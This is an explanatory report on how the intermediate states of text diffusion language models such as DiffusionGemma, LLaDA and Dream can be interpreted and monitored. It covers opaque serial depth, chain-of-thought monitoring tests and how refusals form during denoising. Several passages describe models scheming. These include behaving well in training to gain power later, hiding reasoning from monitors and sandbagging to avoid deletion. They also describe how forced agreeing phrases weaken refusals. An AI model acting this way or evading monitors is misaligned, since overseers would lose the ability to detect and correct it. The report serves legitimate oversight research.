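The same researchers then looked for tasks in which the less likely tokens affect the result. In one, DiffusionGemma had to pick a capital letter from A to W and then write the letter three places after it in the alphabet. Without intervention, it wrote G and J. Partway through denoising, the researchers raised the probability of H at the first position but kept G the most likely token. One step later, the second position switched from J to K, the letter three places after H. The most likely tokens alone would not have explained this change.

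They also added probability to several letters at once, and the corresponding answers all became more likely together more often than chance would predict. This could be because the model represents letters as points on a circle. Moving three places forward would then be a rotation, and rotating a mixture of letters would give the matching mixture of answers. They found no significant effect when the task involved multiplication or absolute values instead.

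This experiment shows that DiffusionGemma can compute with unlikely tokens that someone else has inserted. A second task showed it doing so without intervention. When the model was asked for a word-level palindrome, the canvas first showed "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", which fails because its second and second-to-last words differ. After a few steps, the model switched to a correct palindrome, "All for one and one for all". The probability of the correct phrase had started near zero and grown while the canvas still showed the incorrect one. When the researchers removed the correct phrase's tokens from the distribution partway through, the model no longer switched.

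Engels and colleagues had suspected that the model could hold two sentences with different meanings at once, but had found no convincing example. The palindrome seems to be such an example. The hidden alternative was made up of ordinary words, so an observer who could see the full distribution could have read it. Such cases appear uncommon, since the researchers had to search for them.

### Drafts that take shape out of order

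The distributions between steps are therefore mostly readable, but it is harder to tell how one leads to the next. Engels and colleagues studied this by following individual generations step by step.

**Length before content.** They asked for an explanation of photosynthesis in two sentences. After one denoising step, the model was almost certain that every position beyond the 55th would be padding, the filler after the end of a response, though it hadn't settled the words themselves. The finished response had 50 tokens. Because padding fills everything after the end, the probability $p_i$ of padding at position $i$ is also an estimate of the probability that the response has ended by then. The expected length is therefore

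$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_i (1 - p_i)$$

For example, padding probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 at three positions give an expected length of 1.5 tokens. When Engels and colleagues varied the number of sentences they asked for, the estimate after the first step closely tracked the final length, and two steps later it was almost exact. An autoregressive model may also plan the length of its response, but its output probabilities cover only the next token.

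**A corrected count.** Another prompt was to count the square numbers between 400 and 800, giving the answer first and the reasoning after. By step 4, DiffusionGemma's leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps, it worked out the square roots of the endpoints and changed the answer to 8, with much higher confidence. The first answer would be right if the count included 400, the square of 20. The finished text shows only the corrected answer.

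The model doesn't always correct itself in this way. Sometimes it locks in an answer and the surrounding words before the reasoning has settled. This is common when a correction would change the number of tokens and so shift everything that follows. Engels and colleagues suggest that self-correction may depend on the model staying uncertain about the answer for long enough.

On many coding prompts, the model settled a function's core loop before the variables above it. In the traced example, the function's name and the markers around the code block came before the loop, and the comments and variables came last.

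DiffusionGemma sometimes picks a word before it picks the word's position. While writing a function to check for balanced brackets, it gave the word "bracket" some probability at many neighbouring positions in the function's description. Engels and colleagues call this token smearing. It didn't happen when the model wrote out a Collatz sequence, in which each number depends on the one before, because the model couldn't predict more than one number ahead.

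Smearing can also affect whole passages. Just before the model settled on 9 in the square-numbers example, it was split about equally between a one-digit answer and a two-digit one, most likely 12. The two versions differed in length by one token, so each later word had two possible positions. The intermediate predictions therefore blended two texts, and reading the most likely token at each position could combine words from both.

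In the last example, the model continued a Fibonacci-like sequence, in which each number depends on earlier ones, but had to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It often wrote the 3 first, worked out the following numbers, and then replaced the 3 with "Gold". Sometimes "Gold" never became the top prediction, and the 3 stayed.

The 3 seems to be a working step that the finished text leaves out. Engels and colleagues consider it necessary for the later numbers, but their evidence is only the order in which the numbers appeared. Researchers could test this directly by removing the 3 partway through and checking whether the later numbers change, as the palindrome experiment did with the second phrase.

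In the palindrome and "Gold" examples, the finished text omits something that influenced it, and saved intermediate states could reveal it. Both examples are single generations, chosen because they were interesting. Engels and colleagues list as open questions how often such behaviour occurs and what triggers it.

### The order of commitment

*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) measured the order in which DiffusionGemma commits to tokens by recording when its sampler first accepted each one, in 600 generations across six kinds of task. The paper summarises this order with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if tokens further left always settle first, 0 if position and order are unrelated, and −1 if the order runs from right to left.

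| Task | Kendall's tau | Tokens accepted per step | Pairs of tokens accepted in the same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% |
| Code completion (HumanEval) | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% |
| Code from a description (MBPP) | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Open-ended requests | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% |
| JSON (structured data) | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% |

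DiffusionGemma tends to generate tokens from left to right on every task except JSON, where the brackets and labels are predictable from the start. A process that filled blocks of 16 tokens strictly from left to right would score about 0.95 on the maths, coding and open-ended tasks. Part of the gap between that score and DiffusionGemma's arises because the model accepts many tokens in the same step, which leaves their order undefined.

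The order looks more regular at a larger scale. Asaria and colleagues grouped the maths tokens into blocks and recorded when each block first received a token. Tau rose steadily with block size, from 0.59 for blocks of 4 to 0.91 for blocks of 64. The text as a whole therefore develops roughly from left to right, with much less order among neighbouring words.

These figures describe first acceptance, which isn't always final. The sampler withdrew an accepted token 7.5 times per generation on average, and only 220 of the 600 generations had no withdrawals. The order was similar in those 220.

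Padding can distort such measurements. When Asaria and colleagues included it, tau fell to about −0.9, as if the model wrote backwards, because the padding at the end of the canvas settles first. This fits the early prediction of length that Engels and colleagues observed.

The August replication compared science questions, poems and a task that required the reasoning in reverse order. The model tended to commit to tokens in the logical order of the task, with an added bias towards left to right. The order can therefore be evidence of how the model built its answer. But a token may settle earlier simply because it is easier to predict, so the order can't establish which tokens influenced which.

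### Confidence and early answers

Lower entropy when the model commits to its tokens gives some indication that a maths answer is correct. Asaria and colleagues found that a correct GSM8K answer had lower entropy than an incorrect one in 75% of pairs (95% interval 60% to 88%). All the answers in the lowest-entropy third were correct, compared with 67% and 62% in the other two thirds. On factual questions, the correct answer had lower entropy in 47% of pairs, which is no better than guessing, though only nine answers were wrong.

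Asaria and colleagues also describe the model's commitment as aggressive, because the average entropy of accepted tokens was between 0.002 and 0.012, far below the sampler's limit of 0.1. But that limit applies to the accepted tokens' combined entropy, so the tokens in a batch of 25 can average at most about 0.004 each. The low averages therefore mostly result from the sampler's rule and are weak evidence of how cautious the model is.

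Masked models also often reach their answers early. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) found that LLaDA and Dream could decode up to 99% of test questions correctly in half the usual number of steps. An observer could often read the answer well before generation ends, but would have less time to intervene than the full number of steps suggests.

### Tools that carry over from Gemma 4

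Most interpretability tools were developed for autoregressive models. The August study tested whether three of them still work after Gemma 4 was converted into DiffusionGemma. All three use the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to.

The first tool, a probe, is a small classifier that detects a concept in these vectors. The researchers trained probes on Gemma 4 for 56 concepts, such as whether a text is clickbait, then applied them unchanged to DiffusionGemma, where the probes largely kept their accuracy. Probes trained on DiffusionGemma with bidirectional attention did slightly better, perhaps because attending in both directions organises concepts more clearly or because of the extra training.

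Steering directions largely transferred too. For each of 11 concepts, the researchers computed a direction in the residual stream, then added it during one generation and subtracted it during another. A blinded judge had to pick the text generated with the direction added. For example, a happiness direction computed from Gemma 4 also worked on DiffusionGemma. This is stronger evidence than the probes because it shows the shared directions still affect what the model writes.

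The third tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates an activation's average effect on the final layer over ordinary text and translates that effect into tokens. It also largely transferred. On a poetry task, it showed the rhyming word one line before the model wrote it. In DiffusionGemma, it sometimes found a number at an earlier position than the one where the number appears, which is possible only because positions can use information from later ones.

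The logit lens reads an activation as if it came from the last layer. Engels and colleagues struggled to get useful results from it inside the network, although the distributions between steps were easy to read. The models' activations also differ considerably when compared directly, and the difference grows in later layers. Individual concepts can therefore keep roughly the same directions even when much of the surrounding representation changes.

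### Sparse autoencoders for masked models

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA, and on two autoregressive models of similar size, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. Activations in a diffusion model can come from masked or visible positions, so they trained separate autoencoders for each.

A common test of an autoencoder replaces the model's activations with their reconstruction and measures the loss. In an autoregressive model the loss usually rises, because the reconstruction loses information. In the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, it sometimes fell when the autoencoder used few features. A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so the drop is also a sign of reconstruction error, though Wang and colleagues present it as a favourable result. The autoencoder may be filtering out noise that hinders prediction,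 in which case its features describe a slightly different model from the original.

They also steered the models by adding a feature's direction at every denoising step. The table compares Qwen with Dream, using the autoencoders trained on masked positions. Concept gain measures how much more the text expressed the chosen concept. The overall score adds 0.3 times the relative improvement in perplexity, so it falls when the text becomes less fluent.

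| Layer | Concept gain, Qwen | Concept gain, Dream | Overall score, Qwen | Overall score, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.29 |

Up to layer 14, steering moved Dream towards the concept no more than it moved Qwen. Dream scored higher overall in layers 1 to 10 because it lost less fluency. Its clear advantage was in the two deepest layers, especially layer 27, where steering Qwen hardly worked. The team added the direction at every position in each of 30 steps, so Dream's advantage may come as much from the repeated steering as from any difference in its features.

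How features change also depends on the decoding order. Wang and colleagues had Dream answer 800 GSM8K questions, filling one token per step. Accuracy was 8% when the sampler chose positions at random, and 56% and 59% under two rules that filled the most confident positions first. Under the confidence rules, the features at masked positions changed a lot early and then settled. In the deep layers, features kept changing even after the sampler had fixed a position's token. Under the random order, features changed less throughout.

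A fixed token's features keep changing because a standard masked model recomputes its activations at each step from the visible tokens, and the text around the fixed token changes. The changes therefore don't amount to a hidden memory. Wang and colleagues suggest that such patterns could help design better decoding orders, but they compared only three orders, two of them very similar, so the link to accuracy is still a conjecture.

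The autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on the version trained to follow instructions, except at layer 27, the deepest layer. An overseer could probably reuse most of them after such training, but would need new ones for layer 27, where steering worked best.

### Does it depend on an autoregressive start?

Converting Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma took less than 10% as many tokens as training Gemma 4. Gemma 4's probes and steering directions may therefore work on DiffusionGemma only because fine-tuning left much of the original model intact. A diffusion model trained from scratch has no autoregressive predecessor, so researchers would have to develop such tools for it directly, as Wang and colleagues did for LLaDA.

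The left-to-right lean could also come from the weights a model starts with. Dream started from Qwen 2.5, while LLaDA was trained from scratch, so the two allow a rough comparison. *MDPO* (2025) found that Dream was most confident about the earliest masked positions, much like an autoregressive model, while LLaDA was most confident about both the earliest and the latest. This suggests that the starting weights affect the order, though the two models also differ in their training data and architecture. Some left-to-right order also comes from text itself, since later sentences often depend on earlier ones.

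Other mechanisms don't seem to require autoregressive training. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used causal tracing, which measures how much individual activations contribute to recalling a fact, and found the same pattern in LLaDA and Dream. Early layers processed the subject of the fact, later ones drew on the words describing the relation, and the masked position became important only in the last few layers. LLaDA was never trained autoregressively, so Dream need not have inherited this pattern from Qwen. Such comparisons are scarce, and *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes research into the mechanisms of masked diffusion models as still emerging.

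DiffusionGemma's vectors are readable because the model builds each one from token embeddings, which biases the vectors towards directions that correspond to words. Diffusion models could use or omit this design whether they are converted or trained from scratch. Engels and colleagues warn that a different architecture, or a large amount of reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result, could make the vectors much harder to read. Sigma, whose state within a block consists entirely of vectors, would be a useful second case. Researchers could apply the same cuts to its token probabilities and check whether its scores fall.

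## Whether the reasoning of diffusion language models can be monitored

Overseers of token-by-token models rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A monitor, usually another language model, reads this text and flags signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well an observer can infer relevant facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning and output. Diffusion could reduce monitorability because the model may compute for longer between readable states, or because it may settle its answer before it settles the reasoning printed above it.

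### Why long reasoning appears in the text

Within one pass through a transformer, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a token in the text. A calculation too long for one pass therefore has to use the text as working memory. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that people can usually understand this text because models learn to use words from human writing.

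The argument applies only to hard tasks. On easier ones, a model may write out its reasoning out of habit, which training could remove. Models that cheated or sabotaged a task have written phrases such as "Let's hack" beforehand, but it is unclear how often they needed to write them. Even on a hard task, the text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. Some harmful actions also take little thought.

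Korbak and colleagues also warn that new architectures could let models reason at length without writing anything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning, all else equal, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. DiffusionGemma is a test case because its self-conditioning vectors carry information from the last layer back to the first without turning it into text.

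### Counting opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this concern using opaque serial depth, the length of a model's longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable state.

To count it, they describe the model as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number. Operations that run in parallel count as one level. Adding $n$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ levels, because the circuit can add all the pairs at once, then pairs of the results, and so on.

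The depth of a function $f$ is the longest path $P$ through the shallowest circuit $C$ that computes it:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C} \max_{P \in C} \text{length}(P)$$

A limit on the circuit's size rules out giant lookup tables. If $R$ is the set of readable states and $f^u$ is the function that computes state $u$ from the readable states before it, the opaque serial depth is the largest $\text{Depth}(f^u)$ over all $u$ in $R$.

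Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero.

| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
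| Total | | 9 |

Suppose this network runs three times, with each output becoming the next input. If people can't read the two values passed between runs, the longest opaque path has length 27. If they can, each run starts a new path and the depth stays at 9, however many runs there are. Likewise, the opaque depth of a diffusion model depends on whether people can read the values passed between denoising steps.

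Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so published depths are upper bounds. For Gemma 3 1B, a small autoregressive model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got a depth of 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with an automatic calculator. Permitting a different set of operations gives 1,954. Ratios between models' depths, counted in the same way, are therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

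### The figures for DiffusionGemma

Engels and colleagues ran the calculator on both models with a context of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable states between steps | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable states between steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes 48 steps, the worst case. The two DiffusionGemma figures imply that each step adds 12,435 to the depth and everything else adds a total of 11,136. At the usual 12 to 16 steps, the unreadable case would be 7.6 to 9.9 times as deep as Gemma 4.

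These figures don't grow with the number of canvases, because people can read the finished tokens of each canvas and the self-conditioning vectors reset to zero at the start of the next one.

### Two ways to decide what is readable

Google DeepMind's researchers give two reasons to treat the states between steps as readable. The first is an experiment in which DiffusionGemma kept its benchmark scores when Engels and colleagues reduced each vector to a few likely tokens, most of which were guesses at nearby words in the final text.

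The second reason, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is that typical training doesn't reward a text diffusion model for making an intermediate state useful to later steps in a way that people can't follow. Developers train the model one step at a time to turn corrupted text into human-written text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore rank the intermediate steps of diffusion models as more interpretable than the chain of thought of reasoning models, which reinforcement learning has also shaped.

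This second argument is weaker for DiffusionGemma than for diffusion models in general because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, it depends on training with single steps. DiffusionGemma's second training stage rewarded finished responses, which take many steps to produce, so it may have favoured intermediate states that help later steps. The experiments on the trained model are better evidence than this argument.

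Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, use a stricter rule. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, call a state "natural-language-rooted" only if it meets these conditions:

- The model began by learning to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- The state contains only tokens whose meanings come from that training, with no added vectors or invented symbols.
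- Developers haven't changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its activations.
- Training hasn't passed gradients backwards through the state.

Their measure, NLS depth, is the longest path that avoids such states. Developers can calculate it from the design alone, before training, and ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change it. The table compares this rule with the Google DeepMind researchers' views. COCONUT, a model from Meta, feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input.

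| System | Passed between steps | Google DeepMind's researchers | Redwood's depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, Dream | Tokens and masks | Readable | Low |
| DiffusionGemma | Tokens and averages of token embeddings | Largely readable | High |
| Continuous text diffusion | Noisy embeddings | Readable if each step learns to match text or its embeddings | High |
| COCONUT | Hidden states | Depends on training | High |

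The two groups disagree most directly about averages of token embeddings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these averages readable because they still consist of tokens, and cite evidence that only a few of the possible combinations matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues consider them opaque because an average of several words has no clear equivalent in natural language. Under this rule, DiffusionGemma's vectors would remain opaque even after the cut to eight tokens.

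### Redwood's reasons

Sheffield and colleagues worry mainly about plans that take many steps of reasoning, such as behaving well in training in order to gain power later. A low-depth model has to work out such a plan in its text, while a high-depth model can do so internally, even if it also writes text. If developers train against visible signs of bad intent, a high-depth model could more easily move the incriminating reasoning out of its text.

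They call Google DeepMind's interpretability work worthwhile but doubt that such methods can fully replace written reasoning, and expect the methods to work less well on larger models. Some evidence favours reading internal states. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes earlier studies in which activations predicted misalignment more reliably than the chain of thought did. In one, a probe found misaligned reasoning in a COCONUT-style model whose output looked fine. However, a probe has to be trained to detect a particular problem, while a person reading text may notice one that nobody anticipated.

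The size of the possible jump in depth also matters to Redwood. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the depth of ordinary transformers will double only every three to four years if current trends continue. If the states between steps are opaque, DiffusionGemma's usual 12 to 16 steps amount to about three doublings, or roughly a decade of growth at that rate.

They also mention GPT-6 Astra, which has substantially lower chain-of-thought monitorability than OpenAI's earlier models. Greater depth may have contributed, but they say the cause is unclear.

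### What each side concedes

Engels and colleagues say that their argument for readable states "is not airtight". Written reasoning can mislead, and they think the risk of mislabelling deceptive reasoning as harmless is higher when the text is translated from vectors. They also don't know whether DiffusionGemma's transparency comes from its design or from how Google trained it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that readable states don't necessarily explain how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought often does, because it imitates human reasoning, but a series of drafts may not. Opaque serial depth doesn't measure how much of that explanation is lost.

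Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood make a similar concession about the models they class as low-depth. They suspect that even token-only diffusion will be substantially less legible than a true chain of thought, because the model revises many positions at once and the drafts may look garbled. They think it would also be reasonable to limit a readable step to a small number of tokens, so that a sentence per pass would be fine but 10,000 tokens would be concerning. Under that definition, LLaDA could count as high-depth too.

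NLS depth also does not measure whether the text stays readable after training, and it can overstate the danger of harmless computation. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because of a repeated normalisation that handles 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of monitorability.

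The two approaches suit different decisions. Developers can use Redwood's rule to identify a worrying design before anyone trains it, but the rule can't show whether DiffusionGemma hides any reasoning. The experiments test DiffusionGemma itself, but their results may not hold for a larger model with the same design.

### Monitoring tests against Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues also compared the two models directly, using a set of tests that OpenAI introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and answer and tries to infer something that the tester already knows. There are three kinds of test:

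- **Intervention:** the tester changes the prompt, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's behaviour, the monitor should be able to infer this from the response.
- **Process:** every correct solution has to use one of a few known theorems, and the monitor looks for evidence of at least one.
- **Outcome property:** the task guarantees something about how the model must have behaved. If a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests, for instance, the model must have cheated. The monitor looks for signs of this.

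The score reaches 1 only if the monitor catches every real case and raises no false alarms. Engels and colleagues found DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 similarly monitorable.

The comparison covers only half of the twelve public datasets. It excludes five intervention datasets because at least one model didn't respond enough to the change in the prompt. It also excludes the only outcome-property dataset, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, which leaves four intervention and two process datasets. The excluded datasets include the two closest to deliberate deception, which test whether a model answers wrongly on purpose to avoid deletion and whether it lies about reading a chart it never received. The result therefore supports similar monitorability for hints, an ethical judgement and the use of theorems, but it doesn't show this for misconduct.

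DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 in every test, and Engels and colleagues couldn't equalise the lengths. Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so DiffusionGemma's similar score is somewhat more impressive.

A more serious limitation is that the responses ran over many canvases, and reasoning between canvases works much as it does in an autoregressive model. A monitor might do worse when all the reasoning fits within one canvas of 256 tokens, but nobody has tested this. Testing it would matter more if future models used larger canvases.

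The monitor also read only the finished text. Engels and colleagues suggest giving it the most likely intermediate tokens as well, which could even make DiffusionGemma easier to monitor than Gemma 4. This would take more computation, since even one token per position over 12 to 16 steps would add 3,072 to 4,096 tokens to its input for every canvas.

### Answers that come before their reasoning

When a diffusion model fills in its answer first, everything it fills in later, including any reasoning, depends on that answer. An autoregressive model can also settle on an answer early and then generate reasoning to justify it, but the answer's tokens still come last.

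In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured how often masked diffusion models give answer-first responses, in which the model commits to the answer before the median token of the reasoning printed above it. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 73.9% of LLaDA's responses were answer-first with a canvas of 512 tokens. The answer typically settled 23% of the way through generation, and the median reasoning token settled 50% of the way through.

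The share was 15.9% on the easier GSM8K problems. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised it to 24.5% and lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%. Asking the model to show more reasoning therefore made the text a less reliable guide to the order in which the model settled its answer.

Yeom and colleagues then restricted the sampler so that it could commit only to tokens within 16 positions of the first gap. Without the step-by-step instruction, this restriction corrected 59.5% of the wrong answers in answer-first responses and 16.4% of the other wrong answers. The next table shows what share of its reasoning each model committed to after its answer on MATH-500, and how many percentage points of accuracy the restricted sampler added.

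| Canvas length | LLaDA 8B: after the answer | LLaDA 8B: gain | LLaDA 1.5: after the answer | LLaDA 1.5: gain | Dream: after the answer | Dream: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% | 9.3 | 84% | 13.0 | 2% | 3.2 |
| 512 | 77% | 8.1 | 80% | 6.9 | 2% | 2.4 |
| 1,024 | 2% | 0.4 | 6% | 4.9 | 1% | 5.3 |

With the same weights, LLaDA generated most of its reasoning after the answer on a short canvas and almost none of it on a long one, so answer-first generation depends partly on the sampler's settings. Dream showed almost no answer-first generation in these tests, which may be because its training started from autoregressive weights.

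But Dream also settled on its answer almost immediately when Yeom and colleagues reserved a fixed position for a one-letter answer. Blocking that position for the first half of generation raised Dream's accuracy from 55.3% to 69.7%, while blocking a reasoning token for as long raised it only to 55.8%. Delaying the answer raised the two LLaDA models' accuracy by about three points. This shows that answering too early can cause errors, at least in this format. A developer who reserves a slot for the answer, perhaps to make it easier to extract, could make the problem worse.

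### How the order varies with difficulty

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, gave LLaDA arithmetic problems whose numbers were hidden in distracting text, and asked it to print the answer before the reasoning. The model had 256 positions and 256 steps. The table shows the average step at which the answer was complete, for the usual confidence-based sampler and a left-to-right one.

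| Formula | Most confident first | Left to right |
|---|---|---|
| $X + Y + Z$ | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| $X + Y - Z$ | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| $(X + Y) \times Z$ | 63.1 | 11.9 |
| $(X - Y \times Z) \times W$ | 203.1 | 13.4 |

At one token per step, the model settled the easiest answers after filling only about ten positions and the hardest after filling about 200. The same weights answered early at every difficulty level when forced to work from left to right, so the delay comes from the usual sampler. It left harder answers until later because the model was less confident about them.

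Waiting to settle on an answer helps accuracy when the prompt asks for the answer first. LLaDA scored about 55% on GSM8K whether it had to print its reasoning or its answer first, while the autoregressive Qwen 2.5 scored about 23% when the answer had to come first. Dream lost much more accuracy than LLaDA with this order. Waiting doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though, and at the hardest level LLaDA got only one right.

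DiffusionGemma seems to follow the same pattern. The August 2026 study that cut its vectors to one token also replaced parts of its reasoning with random tokens and checked whether the answer changed. On harder problems, the answer settled later and changed more often. On problems where the random tokens made little difference, the answer settled before the reasoning did, which suggests that the model wrote the reasoning afterwards to fit the expected format.

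This is fairly reassuring for oversight. The answers that a model writes before its reasoning tend to be those that didn't need written reasoning, which fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that only hard tasks force a model to think in text. But difficulty depends on the model, so a more capable one could answer more questions before writing any reasoning.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain when the answer comes first, since LLaDA was answer-first far more often on MATH-500 than on the easier GSM8K. One possible reason is that the sampler compares how predictable the answer is with how predictable the rest of the canvas is, so it still fills in a hard answer first if the reasoning is even harder to predict.

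With a diffusion model, an overseer can record when each token settled and flag responses in which the answer settled first, whereas detecting the same behaviour in an autoregressive model takes probes or experiments on its reasoning. But Yeom and colleagues stress that this record shows when an answer became visible and fixed, not when the network worked it out. An answer that settles at step 5 has already had five full passes of computation.

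### What evidence would change each side's case

Redwood's case would weaken if monitors could catch high-depth models hiding something as easily as low-depth ones. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) outlines a way to test this. A model receives an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and testers prompt or fine-tune it to complete the side task without alerting a monitor that reads its reasoning. Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma would be a well-matched pair to compare. If monitors caught both equally often, even on tasks that fit in one canvas, Redwood's classification would look too strict for DiffusionGemma, though Redwood could still expect larger models to behave differently.

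Google DeepMind's case would weaken if monitors did clearly worse on single-canvas tasks, or if a later model lost accuracy when researchers reduced its vectors to a few tokens. Engels and colleagues also propose fine-tuning DiffusionGemma to reason strategically during denoising and keep that reasoning out of its final answer. If the model learned this easily and its intermediate tokens showed no sign of the reasoning, then readable states in ordinary use would be poor evidence about a model that conceals its reasoning.

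Another of their proposed tests could change either side's view. Autoregressive models struggle with problems that need many steps in sequence when they aren't allowed to write out their reasoning. If DiffusionGemma could solve such problems within one canvas and Gemma 4 could not, the additional depth would be giving it a real ability to reason without writing the steps down. If it did no better, Redwood would have less reason to worry about this model.

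## How refusal forms during denoising and how it is trained

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a finding by Qi and colleagues that in autoregressive models this training aligns only the first few output tokens. Qi and colleagues called this shallow alignment. A response that opens with "I'm sorry" is usually safe throughout, but if it opens by agreeing, the training does little to make the later tokens safe.

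Unlike autoregressive models, text diffusion models don't have to generate the first tokens of a text first, so safety training could be shallow in denoising steps, in positions, or in both.

Jeung and colleagues found that LLaDA's safety training mainly affects the first few denoising steps. They took 150 harmful prompts and had LLaDA's base version, which has no safety training, write harmful responses to them. They then revealed each response one token at a time and compared the base version's next prediction with the instruction-tuned version's. The predictions differed greatly at the first few steps, but the gap soon shrank. It also shrank when they revealed the tokens in random order, so a token's position in the response can't alone explain the decline.

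### Refusal by step and by position

*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines the denoising steps and token positions at which refusals form in LLaDA and Dream. The models' refusals are formulaic. On one set of harmful requests, 97% of LLaDA's safe answers followed the pattern "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." The words "sorry" and "can't" most often became the model's top prediction in the first 8% of denoising steps and roughly the first 8% of positions.

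Early steps and leading positions coincide in ordinary generation. To separate them, the team fixed a refusal phrase somewhere in a 128-token response before denoising began, then let the base models fill in the rest. The table shows the unsafe-answer rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers with harmful content.

| Where the refusal phrase starts | LLaDA-Base | Dream-Base |
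|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| At the start | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| 12.5% of the way along | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| 25% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| 75% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

The refusal phrase worked best at the start of the response, but on LLaDA it halved the unsafe-answer rate even when placed three quarters of the way through. An autoregressive model would have generated the text before the phrase without being able to condition on it. In one base-model response, the text before the phrase became a question asking for help, and the phrase served as the refusal. On Dream, the late phrase made much less difference.

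A phrase agreeing to the request had the opposite effect on the instruction-tuned models, and it also had the most influence at the start. Wang and colleagues call this sensitivity to early commitments "shallow-step alignment".

They also varied the denoising step at which they intervened. If "sorry" or "can't" was the top prediction at any masked position at that step, they committed it immediately. Intervening at the earliest steps made the base models safer, but unsafe-answer rates drifted back towards normal when the intervention came after step 8. The effect may have weakened partly just because the experiment changed nothing when neither word was the top prediction, which presumably happened more often at later steps.

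*DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by forcing "Sorry" into the first position of LLaDA's response, regardless of what the model predicted. The effect still depended on timing, and inserting it early lowered the unsafe-answer rate by about 23 percentage points more than inserting it midway through denoising.

### Refusals that never reach the text

If early refusals work so well, unsafe answers might come from responses in which the model never considered refusing. Wang and colleagues checked this by building a list of refusal tokens. They scored each token $v$ by how much safety training raised its probability on harmful prompts, averaged over the first eight steps and first eight positions:

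$$s(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p_{\text{instruct}}(v) - p_{\text{base}}(v)\,\right]$$

They dropped tokens that were also common in answers to harmless coding prompts, then tracked the remaining refusal tokens across the first 16 positions of each response. The last column gives the longest run of denoising steps in which the refusal tokens kept more than a minimal probability before the position settled.

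| Answers | A refusal token was the top prediction | A refusal token was committed | Longest run, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2.0% | 4.9 |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 |

In nearly all unsafe answers, then, a refusal token was the top candidate at some position and step, but another token overtook it before the sampler committed to one. The 98% probably overstates how often LLaDA "nearly refused", because its list of refusal tokens includes "but", "information" and "provide". A compliant answer could also contain these words, and a filter based on coding prompts wouldn't necessarily catch them. The lengths of the runs are also hard to interpret causally, since a run ends as soon as the sampler commits to another token.

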